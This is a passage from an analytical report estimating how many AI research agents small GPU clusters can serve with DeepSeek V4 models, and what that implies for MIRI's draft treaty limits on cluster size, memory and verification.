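Longer reasoning can use up much of this saving. On Humanity's Last Exam, Flash needs maximum effort to score 34.8%, about what Pro scores at high effort (34.5%). DeepSeek allowed up to 384,000 tokens at maximum effort and 128,000 at high effort on such tests. If answers grow in proportion to the limit, Flash writes three times as many tokens as Pro and the saving falls to a factor of about 1.3. Answers may grow less than that. On Terminal-Bench, longer reasoning doesn't close the gap at all. If Flash at maximum effort wrote over 3.6 times as many tokens there as Pro without reasoning, it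 would do more arithmetic per solved task.

Tasks that a model never solves shrink the saving further. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for OpenAI's GPT-5 over six runs of each task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

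In the worst case, Flash never solves any of the tasks it fails, so the group has to give them all to Pro. Each task then takes one Flash attempt, at 13 units of arithmetic per token, and each task Flash fails also takes a Pro attempt, at 49 units. On Terminal-Bench, where Flash fails 43.1% of tasks, that is 13 + 0.431 × 49 ≈ 34 units, so using Pro alone takes about 1.4 times as much arithmetic. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for other tests.

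| Test | Saving if retries work | Saving if Pro must redo every failure |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| BrowseComp | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Toolathlon | 3.5 | 1.3 |

In the last column, the two models together solve at least as many tasks as Pro would alone, apart from chance. The true saving probably lies between the two columns, because some of Flash's failures are bad luck. Both columns assume that a checker can tell failed attempts from successful ones without using extra compute. They also assume that arithmetic limits the speed, which is true only of very large fleets.

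### Accelerators for the experiments

A research agent also uses accelerators for its experiments. *CLEAR* (2026), which tests agents on MLE-Bench Lite and PaperBench, gave every run 24 hours and an Nvidia A800 with 80 GB of memory. In PaperBench, an agent has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, including their code and experiments.

Each attempt uses so much hardware that a weaker agent can need more of it per medal than a stronger one. In Du and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B won a medal in 37.9% of its attempts, so it used up to 12/0.379, or about 32, H200-hours per medal. V4-Pro used up to 19. Neither figure includes inference. Earlier figures from SemiAnalysis imply that one B300 can serve about 23 reference agents with V4-Pro, so writing the text for a 12-hour attempt takes about half a B300-hour. Counting that generously as two H200-hours per attempt raises V4-Pro's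 total to 22 H200-hours per medal. The small model would need over 40% more, even without counting its inference.

The 12 hours are an upper limit, since an agent leaves its accelerator idle while it thinks or writes code. But experiments also take a large part of the computing power at real laboratories. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes from media reports that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments. Small models therefore save the most on work with few or short experiments, such as writing and checking code. Where experiments are long, it is worth using an agent that chooses them well.

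### How quickly small models catch up

Small models improve so quickly that a comparison like this one goes out of date within months. Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on one consumer graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, matched the performance of the leading models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Some pairs from its data, which ends in August 2025, show this lag on GPQA Diamond.

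| Leading model | Score | Small model that caught up | Score | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 31 | Phi-3 Medium, 14 billion parameters | 33 | 10 months |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 49 | QwQ-32B-Preview, 33 billion | 56 | 6 months |
| o1, December 2024 | 75 | EXAONE 4.0, 32 billion | 74 | 7 months |

Epoch AI warns that the real delay may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to train them for particular benchmarks. The delay also depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek says that V4-Flash at maximum effort reasons about as well as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which came out only four to five months earlier. On knowledge and long agent tasks, Flash still trails V4-Pro, which was released at the same time.

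The 2026 results are also mixed. MLExpert matched Kimi K3 on MLE-Bench Lite within the same year, winning about twice as many medals as the model it started from. At 4 bits per weight, it would take about 20 GB and fit on a 32 GB RTX 5090. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open models of any size six to seven months behind closed ones in October 2026. Models that fit on one card are probably further behind.

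Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware and from competition, neither of which helps a group with a fixed number of chips. The rest comes from better algorithms, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes their estimate of that part as a factor of about 3 each year. At that rate, a model with Flash's arithmetic per token would reach Pro's present level in a little over a year. The estimate comes from benchmark scores, so it probably applies better to checkable work than to work that requires judgment.

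### Mixed fleets

The usual reply to these losses is that a fleet can mix model sizes, with a large model planning the work and checking the results and small models doing the routine steps in between. Judging by OpenAI's figures, monitoring a training run may be one of those routine steps, since models succeed at it far more often than at writing inference code.

The saving depends on what share of the tokens the large model writes. If Pro writes a share f and Flash writes the rest, the fleet does f + (1 − f)/3.8 times as much arithmetic as one that uses only Pro.

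| Share of tokens written by Pro | Arithmetic, compared with Pro alone | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 3.8 |
| 10% | 0.34 | 3.0 |
| 25% | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 1.6 |

Even a small share of planning and checking by Pro noticeably reduces the saving. Pro also has to read what Flash writes, and reading a token takes as much arithmetic as writing one. If Pro read all of Flash's output, the fleet would do more arithmetic than if Pro had worked alone. Reading takes much less chip time than writing, though, and in the coding-agent traces of Yuan and colleagues it took at most 9% of the model's time. A checker that reads only summaries and test results would save more, but it would miss mistakes that the summaries leave out.

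A mixed fleet also has to hold both models in memory. At 4 bits, Flash takes at least 150 GB, which adds two or three H100s to the ten or so that Pro needs. A fleet too small to keep Pro's chips busy would therefore need more hardware to run both models than to run Pro alone.

*D-Skill* tested a simple form of this division of labour. With written lessons, the weaker model came within 9 points of the stronger one on spreadsheet tasks, at about a seventh of the cost per solved task. Research should benefit less, because each experiment changes the plan, so the large model would often have to write new instructions.

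A large model helps most at the steps a small model would get wrong, but those steps are hard to identify in advance. Lyu and colleagues found that calling a more precise version of the model whenever a quantized agent was unsure was not clearly better than calling it at random. A small model that has to decide when to ask a large one for help probably has the same problem. Having the large model review at fixed points, such as before each long experiment, avoids the problem but uses tokens on many steps that were already right.

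### Many weak agents or a few strong ones

If small models are cheap enough, a group could run many more of them and hope that the number of models makes up for their lower ability. This works best when a task divides into independent pieces. METR does not count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or many AI calls could share them. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Searching the literature or testing many settings of a training method is like the set of mathematics problems, while working out why a new method fails is more like debugging.

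Repeating a task many times without splitting it up helps only up to a point. The table shows the share of tasks that at least one attempt solves, based on METR's result for GPT-5 and the assumption that attempts at tasks with mixed results succeed half the time.

| Attempts per task | If every attempt had a 50% chance | With a third of tasks always solved and a third never |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
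| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 4 | 94% | 65% |
| 8 | over 99% | 67% |

Using eight times as much computation solves a third more tasks, but no number of attempts would solve the rest. Running several different small models might help if they failed on different tasks, but the coding agents in *BOBA* often failed on the same request.

Someone also has to pick out the good results, and unreliable checks let through a larger share of bad ones when the model is weak. If a checker wrongly accepted one in ten bad results, then at the pass rates on DeepSeek's engineering tasks, 96% of the results accepted from Opus 4.5 would be correct, but only 61% of those from Haiku 4.5. METR found that AI agents score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests do, so automatic tests alone would accept many flawed results. In METR's evaluation-design task, staff found none of the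 designs useful, and a thousand more from weaker models would mostly have added to the staff's reading.

The case for many weak agents is strongest where a score can be used to pick the best attempt. If attempts were independent, three by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at each MLE-Bench competition would win a medal in 76% of competitions, slightly more than Kimi K3 wins with one attempt each. The real figure would be lower because attempts at the same competition are not independent, and the three attempts would take up to 36 H200-hours of experiments instead of 12.

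People's time also matters when they work alongside the agents. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours of active work to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. The two models differ in generation as well as ability, and this was a pilot with a single task. Still, in a group with few researchers and a weaker model, the researchers' time may limit the work more than accelerators do.

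## A worked fleet under a treaty limit

How many agents a small cluster can run matters to anyone who sets or checks a legal limit on clusters. The most detailed proposal for such a limit comes from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress toward superintelligence until it can proceed safely. No government has adopted the draft, and the MIRI team writes that the political will for it does not yet exist.

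### What the limit covers

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 total operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Owners must register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, so that inspectors can see what the chips are doing. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if their servers exchange data at more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on one job.

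The drafters chose 16 mainly to fit the training limits. They calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so an unregistered cluster could hardly complete a banned run. Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in 2025, far more than hobbyists spend. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the threshold as a way to prevent the training of superintelligence while exempting most household and personal use.

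In April 2026, MIRI added a memory limit to its definition, so a cluster now also counts if its accelerators have more than 1,280 GB of fast memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the old definition made it too easy to spread one training run over many small sites. In MIRI's simulations, the memory limit nearly doubled the cost of such a run and required five times as many sites.

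Both limits are therefore about training. The drafters wrote that controls on inference (running finished models) would have to be more invasive. In August 2025, they also judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for running them to bring superintelligence much closer. But they added that governments would have to control inference too once a model could automate much of AI development. That point now looks much nearer. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter saying that the companies were close to fully automating AI research. IFP, a US think tank, examined the letter and found that the claim was uncertain but had empirical support.

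Registration would not by itself stop a research fleet either. Inspectors at registered sites would mostly look for banned training. One method in the draft is to connect the chips with slow cables, because training needs much more bandwidth than inference. Agents that run an existing model only need inference, so slow cables would not stop them.

### Which models fit

The memory limit determines which models an unregistered cluster can hold. The table is for 16 H100s and uses the weights as their developers released them, except for Kimi K2.6, where it uses Epoch AI's figure of exactly 4 bits per weight.

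| Model | Weights | Share of 1,280 GB | Left for contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | about 1,560 GB | 122% | none |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, August release | 893 GB | 70% | 387 GB |
| Kimi K2.6 | 500 GB | 39% | 780 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, July release | 167 GB | 13% | 1,113 GB |

The V4-Pro figure comes from vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, which lists 865 GB for the April preview and 893 GB for the August release, which adds a module for speculative decoding. The same page has another figure of about 960 GB, which would leave only 320 GB for contexts. One of its recipes runs the model on a single server of eight H200s and limits each text to 800,000 tokens to save memory. That server has about 1,130 GB of memory and the same computing power as eight H100s, so it falls below both treaty limits.

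The H100 cannot calculate with 4-bit numbers, but it can apparently still use these weights. This matters because V4-Pro would take about 1,600 GB at 8 bits and not fit. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* mentions a report of V4-Flash running on two H100 NVL chips, which have 188 GB between them. The 8-bit version that Thunder Compute, a cloud provider, recommends for H100s takes about 294 GB and would not have fit, so the software must have kept the experts at 4 bits in memory.

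Kimi K3 exceeds the memory limit by only 22%. Its weights would fit at 3 bits each, though Kimi K2.5 lost more than ten points on hard tests when researchers compressed it to a similar size. Drafters should not rely on the limit to exclude a model that is only slightly too large.

### How many agents 16 H100s could serve

No one seems to have published V4-Pro's throughput on H100s with agent traffic, so this estimate starts from newer chips. The earlier benchmarks imply about 260 output tokens a second per chip in vLLM's test on GB300s and about 460 at the peak of SemiAnalysis' test on B300s. Both chips read memory about 2.4 times as fast as an H100, and memory bandwidth usually limits decode speed, so dividing by 2.4 gives 108 to 192 tokens a second per H100. Sixteen H100s would then generate about 1,700 to 3,100 tokens a second, enough for 87 to 153 reference agents.

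There may not be enough memory for that many agents. vLLM's 12 GB300s served 256 sessions with 3,456 GB of memory, which left up to 10 GB per session after one copy of the weights. If agents on H100s needed that much, 387 GB would hold only about 40 of them.

V4-Pro's design suggests that an agent could need much less memory. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro inference benchmarks*, about half of the 61 layers store one vector of 512 numbers in the context cache for every 4 tokens, and the others store one for every 128 tokens. At 8 bits per number, the cache takes about 4 kB per token, or 0.5 GB for a text of 128,000 tokens, a ninth of what Kimi K2.6 needs. Real systems use more than this because they keep old contexts for reuse and sometimes store copies on several chips. A range of 40 to 150 reference agents for V4-Pro is therefore reasonable, and good software would bring the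 number closer to 150.

V4-Flash does 3.8 times less arithmetic per token than V4-Pro and reads 5.3 times fewer bytes of weights, so the same approach gives a larger fleet. If we scale by the smaller factor, 16 H100s could serve 330 to 580 reference agents. A post on Nvidia's developer forum, *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, provides an estimate of the memory each agent needs. A user ran the model on two desktop machines with 128 GB each and, after loading the weights, had room for 2.46 million tokens of context. That is enough for 19 agents with 128,000 tokens each, so an agent needed at most 5 GB. On 16 H100s, 1,113 GB would hold about 220 such agents.

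| Model | Agents that memory holds, cautious estimate | Agents that measured speed allows | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40 | 87 to 153 | 40 to 150 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 220 | 330 to 580 | 200 to 600 |

Poor software could push the fleet well below these ranges. vLLM describes a test on eight of Huawei's Ascend chips in which V4-Flash had room for only 887,046 tokens of context in about 145 GB, or 21 GB per agent. At that rate, a system of 16 H100s would hold about 50 agents. The division by 2.4 also does not account for the slow links between the two servers that would house the H100s.

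Memory limits how many agents the cluster can run in both cases. At the low end the limit is the space for contexts, and at the high end it is the speed at which the chips can read the weights. Arithmetic is far from being the limit. If 150 agents each write 20 tokens a second with V4-Pro, they use less than 2% of the operations that 16 H100s can perform, and reading new tool results adds perhaps another 13%. The treaty's main unit, operations per second, is therefore a poor measure of how many agents a cluster can run, although it is a good measure of what the cluster can train.

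The same holds when newer chips replace the H100s. Six GB300s count as about 15 H100s by 16-bit performance. Together they have 1,728 GB of memory, so without the memory limit an unregistered cluster could hold Kimi K3. With it, the largest unregistered cluster has four GB300s, which would serve roughly 50 to 90 reference agents with V4-Pro. MIRI added the memory limit because of distributed training, but it also restricts inference.

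### The effect of long inputs

These ranges assume agents like those in the benchmarks, with texts of around 100,000 tokens. Shorter or longer texts would change the result more than any of the three techniques. Epoch AI modelled the effect of text length for Kimi K2.6 on racks of 72 GB200 or GB300 chips.

Like Erdil's model, it uses the longer of two times, the time for arithmetic and the time for moving data. For requests with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens on a GB200 rack, arithmetic takes 1.5 milliseconds per request. Moving data takes 869 milliseconds for the weights, which all requests share, plus 0.5 milliseconds per request. The two times are equal at about 870 simultaneous requests. With 25,000 input tokens, they are equal at 130.

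Epoch AI then fitted the model to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, a model with the same structure. The fit suggests that chips reach about 65% of their peak arithmetic and 30% of their peak memory speed, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections lower the estimate for a rack from 640,000 to 400,000 output tokens a second. None of the runs with the highest throughput used a full rack, so the final figures are extrapolations.

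The table's H100 figures are Epoch AI's throughput per chip divided by 2.4, the ratio of memory speeds, and by 6, the average ratio of arithmetic speeds when the newer chips use 4 bits and the H100 uses 8.

| Input tokens per request | Output tokens a second per newer chip | Reference agents on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 5,900 | 800 to 2,000 |
| 25,000 | 1,800 | 240 to 600 |
| 128,000 | 150 | 20 to 50 |

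The same cluster serves 40 times as many agents with short texts as with long ones. The figure in the last row is probably too low for real agents, because Epoch AI treats each request as new, whereas agents get most of their input from the cache. Still, a verifier who knows only the number of chips at a site cannot tell whether the site supports dozens of agents or hundreds.

Epoch AI's corrections can also be used to check the V4-Pro estimate. At 30% of peak speed, 16 H100s read 893 GB in about 56 milliseconds. With the 5-millisecond delay, each agent gets about 16 tokens a second, slightly less than a reference agent needs. The fleet would therefore depend on speculative decoding, which Epoch AI says can triple decode speed at a given batch size. V4-Flash would reach about 64 tokens a second per agent without speculative decoding.

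### Combining the savings

Multiplying the best figure for each of the three techniques exaggerates their combined effect, because the figures apply to different resources. A sparse model does 33 times less arithmetic than a dense model of the same size. Low precision shrinks the weights 3.6 times, and moving from V4-Pro to V4-Flash shrinks them another 5.3 times. The product is about 630, but no fleet saves that much hardware.

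| Model | Weights in memory | H100s to hold them | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 1.6 trillion parameters, 16 bits | 3,200 GB | 40 | 3,200 billion |
| V4-Pro, if it used 16 bits | 3,200 GB | 40 | 98 billion |
| V4-Pro as released | 893 GB | 12 | 98 billion |
| V4-Flash as released | 167 GB | 3 | 26 billion |

Down the table, the number of H100s needed to hold the model falls from 40 to 3, a factor of about 13. Sparsity doesn't contribute to this reduction, and a fleet of 150 agents makes little use of the computing capacity that sparsity frees.

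An estimate of what a group could do with downloaded weights should start from the third row, because V4-Pro already includes the savings from sparsity and 4-bit experts. The group could reduce its hardware further by switching to a smaller model, which saves a factor of 4 to 5, or by rounding below 4 bits, which at best halves the memory and makes the model less accurate. A distilled model of V4-Flash's size would save as much hardware as V4-Flash itself.

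### Adjusting for quality

More agents do not produce proportionally more research if each one is weaker. DeepSeek's summer releases have newer scores than the April previews. The last two columns show arithmetic per solved task, calculated as before but with the newer scores.

| Test | Flash, July | Pro, August | Saving if retries work | Saving if Pro redoes failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.7 | 87.9 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
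| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 54.4 | 62.7 | 3.3 | 1.4 |

Flash therefore solves 1.4 to 3.5 times as many tasks as V4-Pro on the same chips, though it runs 3.8 times as many agents. On tasks that a program can check, a group limited to 16 H100s would probably still do better with Flash. Flash would also be easier to run, since V4-Pro fills 70% of the memory before the first agent starts. Running both models would take 1,060 GB and leave little room for contexts.

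At the token counts Epoch AI reports for GPT-5, one reference agent does 0.2 to 2 working days of human software work each day, and 100 agents do 20 to 200 working days.

None of this applies to research that requires judgment, at which METR found even the leading models weak. A Flash agent's success rate on such work may be close to zero, in which case the size of the fleet hardly matters.

### Accelerators for experiments

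The strongest reason to doubt these fleet sizes is that they leave no chips for experiments. Distillation, quantization and sparse experts reduce the hardware needed to run the agents' model, but an experiment that trains a model on one H100 for a day still needs that chip for the full day.

Suppose the group runs V4-Flash on 4 of its 16 H100s and uses the other 12 for experiments. The 4 chips could serve roughly 30 to 145 agents. In the machine-learning competitions described earlier, each agent had an H200 to itself for up to 12 hours. Twelve H100s could support at most 24 such attempts a day, enough to keep 12 agents busy. The other agents would have to do work that needs no accelerator, such as reading papers, writing code or checking results. A group running experiments of this size would run short of chips for experiments long before it ran short of chips for inference.

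How much this slows research depends on how large the experiments must be. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the hardware and the number of operations used to develop each of 36 pre-training improvements in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The table shows four of them. The last column gives the time that 16 H100s would need at the speed the treaty's drafters assume.

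| Improvement | Hardware, in H100s | Operations | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, the design behind current language models | 0.09 | 4 × 10^19 | 42 minutes |
| AdamW, a rule for updating weights | 0.3 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 19 minutes |
| FlashAttention, a faster attention routine | 2.6 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 11 hours |
| ZeRO, a way to split training over many chips | 51 | negligible | – |

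A cap of 8 H100s would still have allowed about half of the 36 improvements. A quarter of them took almost no operations, because they rearranged a calculation without changing its result. But testing these can require many chips at once. ZeRO, for example, would not have been possible on 16 H100s.

These figures probably understate how much hardware research needs. Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, not failed attempts or later tests at larger scale. The study also leaves out post-training and everything companies have kept secret. The hardware behind each improvement grew by a factor of 2.14 a year, and if that continues, the median in 2028 will be about 1,000 H100s. But researchers with few chips would stop unpromising runs earlier and look for ideas that need little compute to test. Barnett concludes that caps on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic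 progress dramatically.

Aaron Scher, one of the treaty's drafters, writes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that, according to practitioners, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and that several of the most important past improvements gave different benefits at different scales. A group with 16 H100s could therefore find many candidate ideas but could not tell which would improve a frontier model. Finding out would take a much larger cluster, which would be easier to detect. Researchers disagree about how strongly computing power limits AI research overall, and no public evidence settles the question.

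Even a fleet with modest output could matter under a treaty, because it would face little competition. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and guesses that a ban would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level. With 20,000 people, that would leave the equivalent of 200 to 2,000 full-time researchers. A fleet of 200 to 600 agents falls within that range, although an agent is not equivalent to a researcher.

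### Lower limits

The drafters expect that the coalition may have to lower the limit from 16 to 8 H100-equivalents. The table shows what each memory limit would exclude, counting 80 GB per H100.

| Limit, in H100s | Memory | Largest model above that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,280 GB | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| 8 | 640 GB | Kimi K2.6 |
| 4 | 320 GB | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| 2 | 160 GB | none |

A limit of 8 H100s would rule out V4-Pro, but a fleet could switch to V4-Flash and lose a few points on checkable tasks. Ruling out V4-Flash would take a limit of about 2 H100s. That limit would also cover the pair of desktop machines in the forum post, which conflicts with the aim of sparing personal use. Even then, the 35-billion-parameter model that matched Kimi K3 in machine-learning competitions would fit on one consumer graphics card.

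Finding small clusters is also difficult. The drafters think that intelligence services can probably locate sites with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that inspectors probably cannot reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s, and Scher knows of no method that would find all clusters of 8. A lower limit thus gives inspectors more legal power over clusters that they mostly cannot find. It would still help when a tip or a sales record leads them to one.

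For inference, a memory limit works better than a limit on operations, because memory determines both the largest model a cluster can hold and roughly how many agents it can serve. The present draft sets both limits at the level of 16 H100s. The coalition could lower the memory limit alone, for instance to 640 GB. This would affect few people who use chips for purposes other than large language models, but it would cover some ordinary servers with newer chips, because those chips have more memory for the same computing power.

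### Limits that change over time

A fixed limit loses its effect as models improve. The drafters cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, so the smallest cluster that inspectors must watch shrinks at the same rate. A limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years, and less than one after three.

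Inference has recently improved faster than that. The April preview of V4-Flash scored 7.3 on DeepSWE, and the July release scored 54.4 with the same number of parameters. According to vLLM, the July release also beat the April preview of V4-Pro on every agent benchmark DeepSeek published. The memory required for the V4-Pro preview's level of agent skill therefore fell about fivefold in just over three months. Benchmarks exaggerate such gains when developers train for them, but a limit that a verifier set in April to exclude V4-Pro's abilities would have been out of date by August.

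Under the draft, the head of the coalition's technical body can lower the cluster limit immediately when delay would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council at first consists of the United States and China, and either country can veto the change. The draft would also ban research that makes models more efficient, in the hope of avoiding constant reductions to the limit. The ban would slow efficiency gains, but models already released would keep their abilities.

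The treaty's training limits do little to stop a group from distilling a small model for its fleet. By the earlier estimate, one training pass for a 32-billion-parameter student takes 7.7 × 10^20 operations, less than a tenth of the level at which the treaty requires approval. A threshold low enough to cover distillation would also cover a great deal of harmless training.

### Checks that do not depend on chip counts

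Scher listed 28 mechanisms for checking a ban on AI research. Eight target secret projects, 12 target organizations that have declared themselves, 5 concern the use of declared chips, and 3 are meant to keep models and methods from spreading. He considers secret data centers the hardest problem, because they could run both the experiments and the inference for a research project.

Whistleblowers and intelligence work are the most promising ways to find such sites. A whistleblower program could copy the one at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates both whistleblower programs and interviews with researchers as highly feasible within a year. But a whistleblower program's success depends on how many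 accomplices a project has and how loyal they are, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. MIRI expects a secret training run spread over tens of thousands of sites to leak because so many technicians would have to visit them. But a single cluster of 16 H100s needs only a handful of people, and if agents do the research, there may be few researchers to interview.

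The Chemical Weapons Convention is a good legal precedent for inspections. It gives every member state the right to demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, although no state has ever used it. A similar right in an AI treaty could get inspectors into a suspected data center quickly, but someone would first have to suspect it. That would be hard with a small fleet, because chips are the only input to AI research with a noticeable physical footprint, and 16 of them fit in two servers.

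Inspectors could run classifiers over all inputs and outputs of models on declared chips, and flag text that looks like banned research. Many AI companies already do this for other prohibited uses. It would catch agents on registered clusters, where the present draft would let them work undisturbed. But a fleet needs so few chips that the method gives confidence only if nearly all chips are declared. Inspectors could instead restrict declared chips to approved models, but the closest precedent, copy protection for digital media, has a poor record.

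A group that secretly finds a promising method on a small cluster would want to test it at scale, and under a working treaty nearly all large clusters would be declared. If inspectors reviewed the code of every large training run for methods that did not exist before the treaty, they could catch the results of secret research even without finding the fleet that produced them. Scher counts this among the most valuable mechanisms, although it would not catch a group that has its own large secret cluster.

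| Option | What it does about a fleet on 16 H100s | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lower chip limit | Rules out the largest models | Small clusters are hard to find |
| Lower memory limit | Rules out large models on all types of chip | Small models still fit |
| Regular reductions | Keeps pace with better models | Reaches consumer hardware within about three years |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Can reveal a fleet of any size | Few people need to know about it |
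| Monitoring of inference | Catches agents on declared chips | Misses undeclared chips |
| Review of large training runs | Stops a fleet's results from reaching large models | Misses large secret clusters |

Much of the technology for these checks still has to be built. Baker and colleagues describe monitoring devices in and next to AI chips that could confirm what the chips are doing, but their study covers projects that use thousands of chips for months, and the devices would work only on chips that inspectors already know about. IFP recommends that the US government build a fully verifiable data center as a demonstration, and that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power without other countries' cooperation. Scher warns that governments could use many of the mechanisms for political repression or surveillance. The risk is greater for software that watches researchers'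 computers than for a whistleblower hotline.

The remaining option is to keep capable models from spreading. Without the weights of a model that can do research, a cluster of 16 H100s is useful only for experiments. Developers could withhold the weights of such models and protect them better, and a treaty could restrict their export, as the Wassenaar Arrangement has done since 2013 for some kinds of hacking software. This works at any fleet size, and nobody has to find small clusters, but it is too late for models that are already public. DeepSeek released V4-Pro under a license that lets anyone copy and use it, so whoever sets a limit now has to assume that every group with enough memory can run at least that model.
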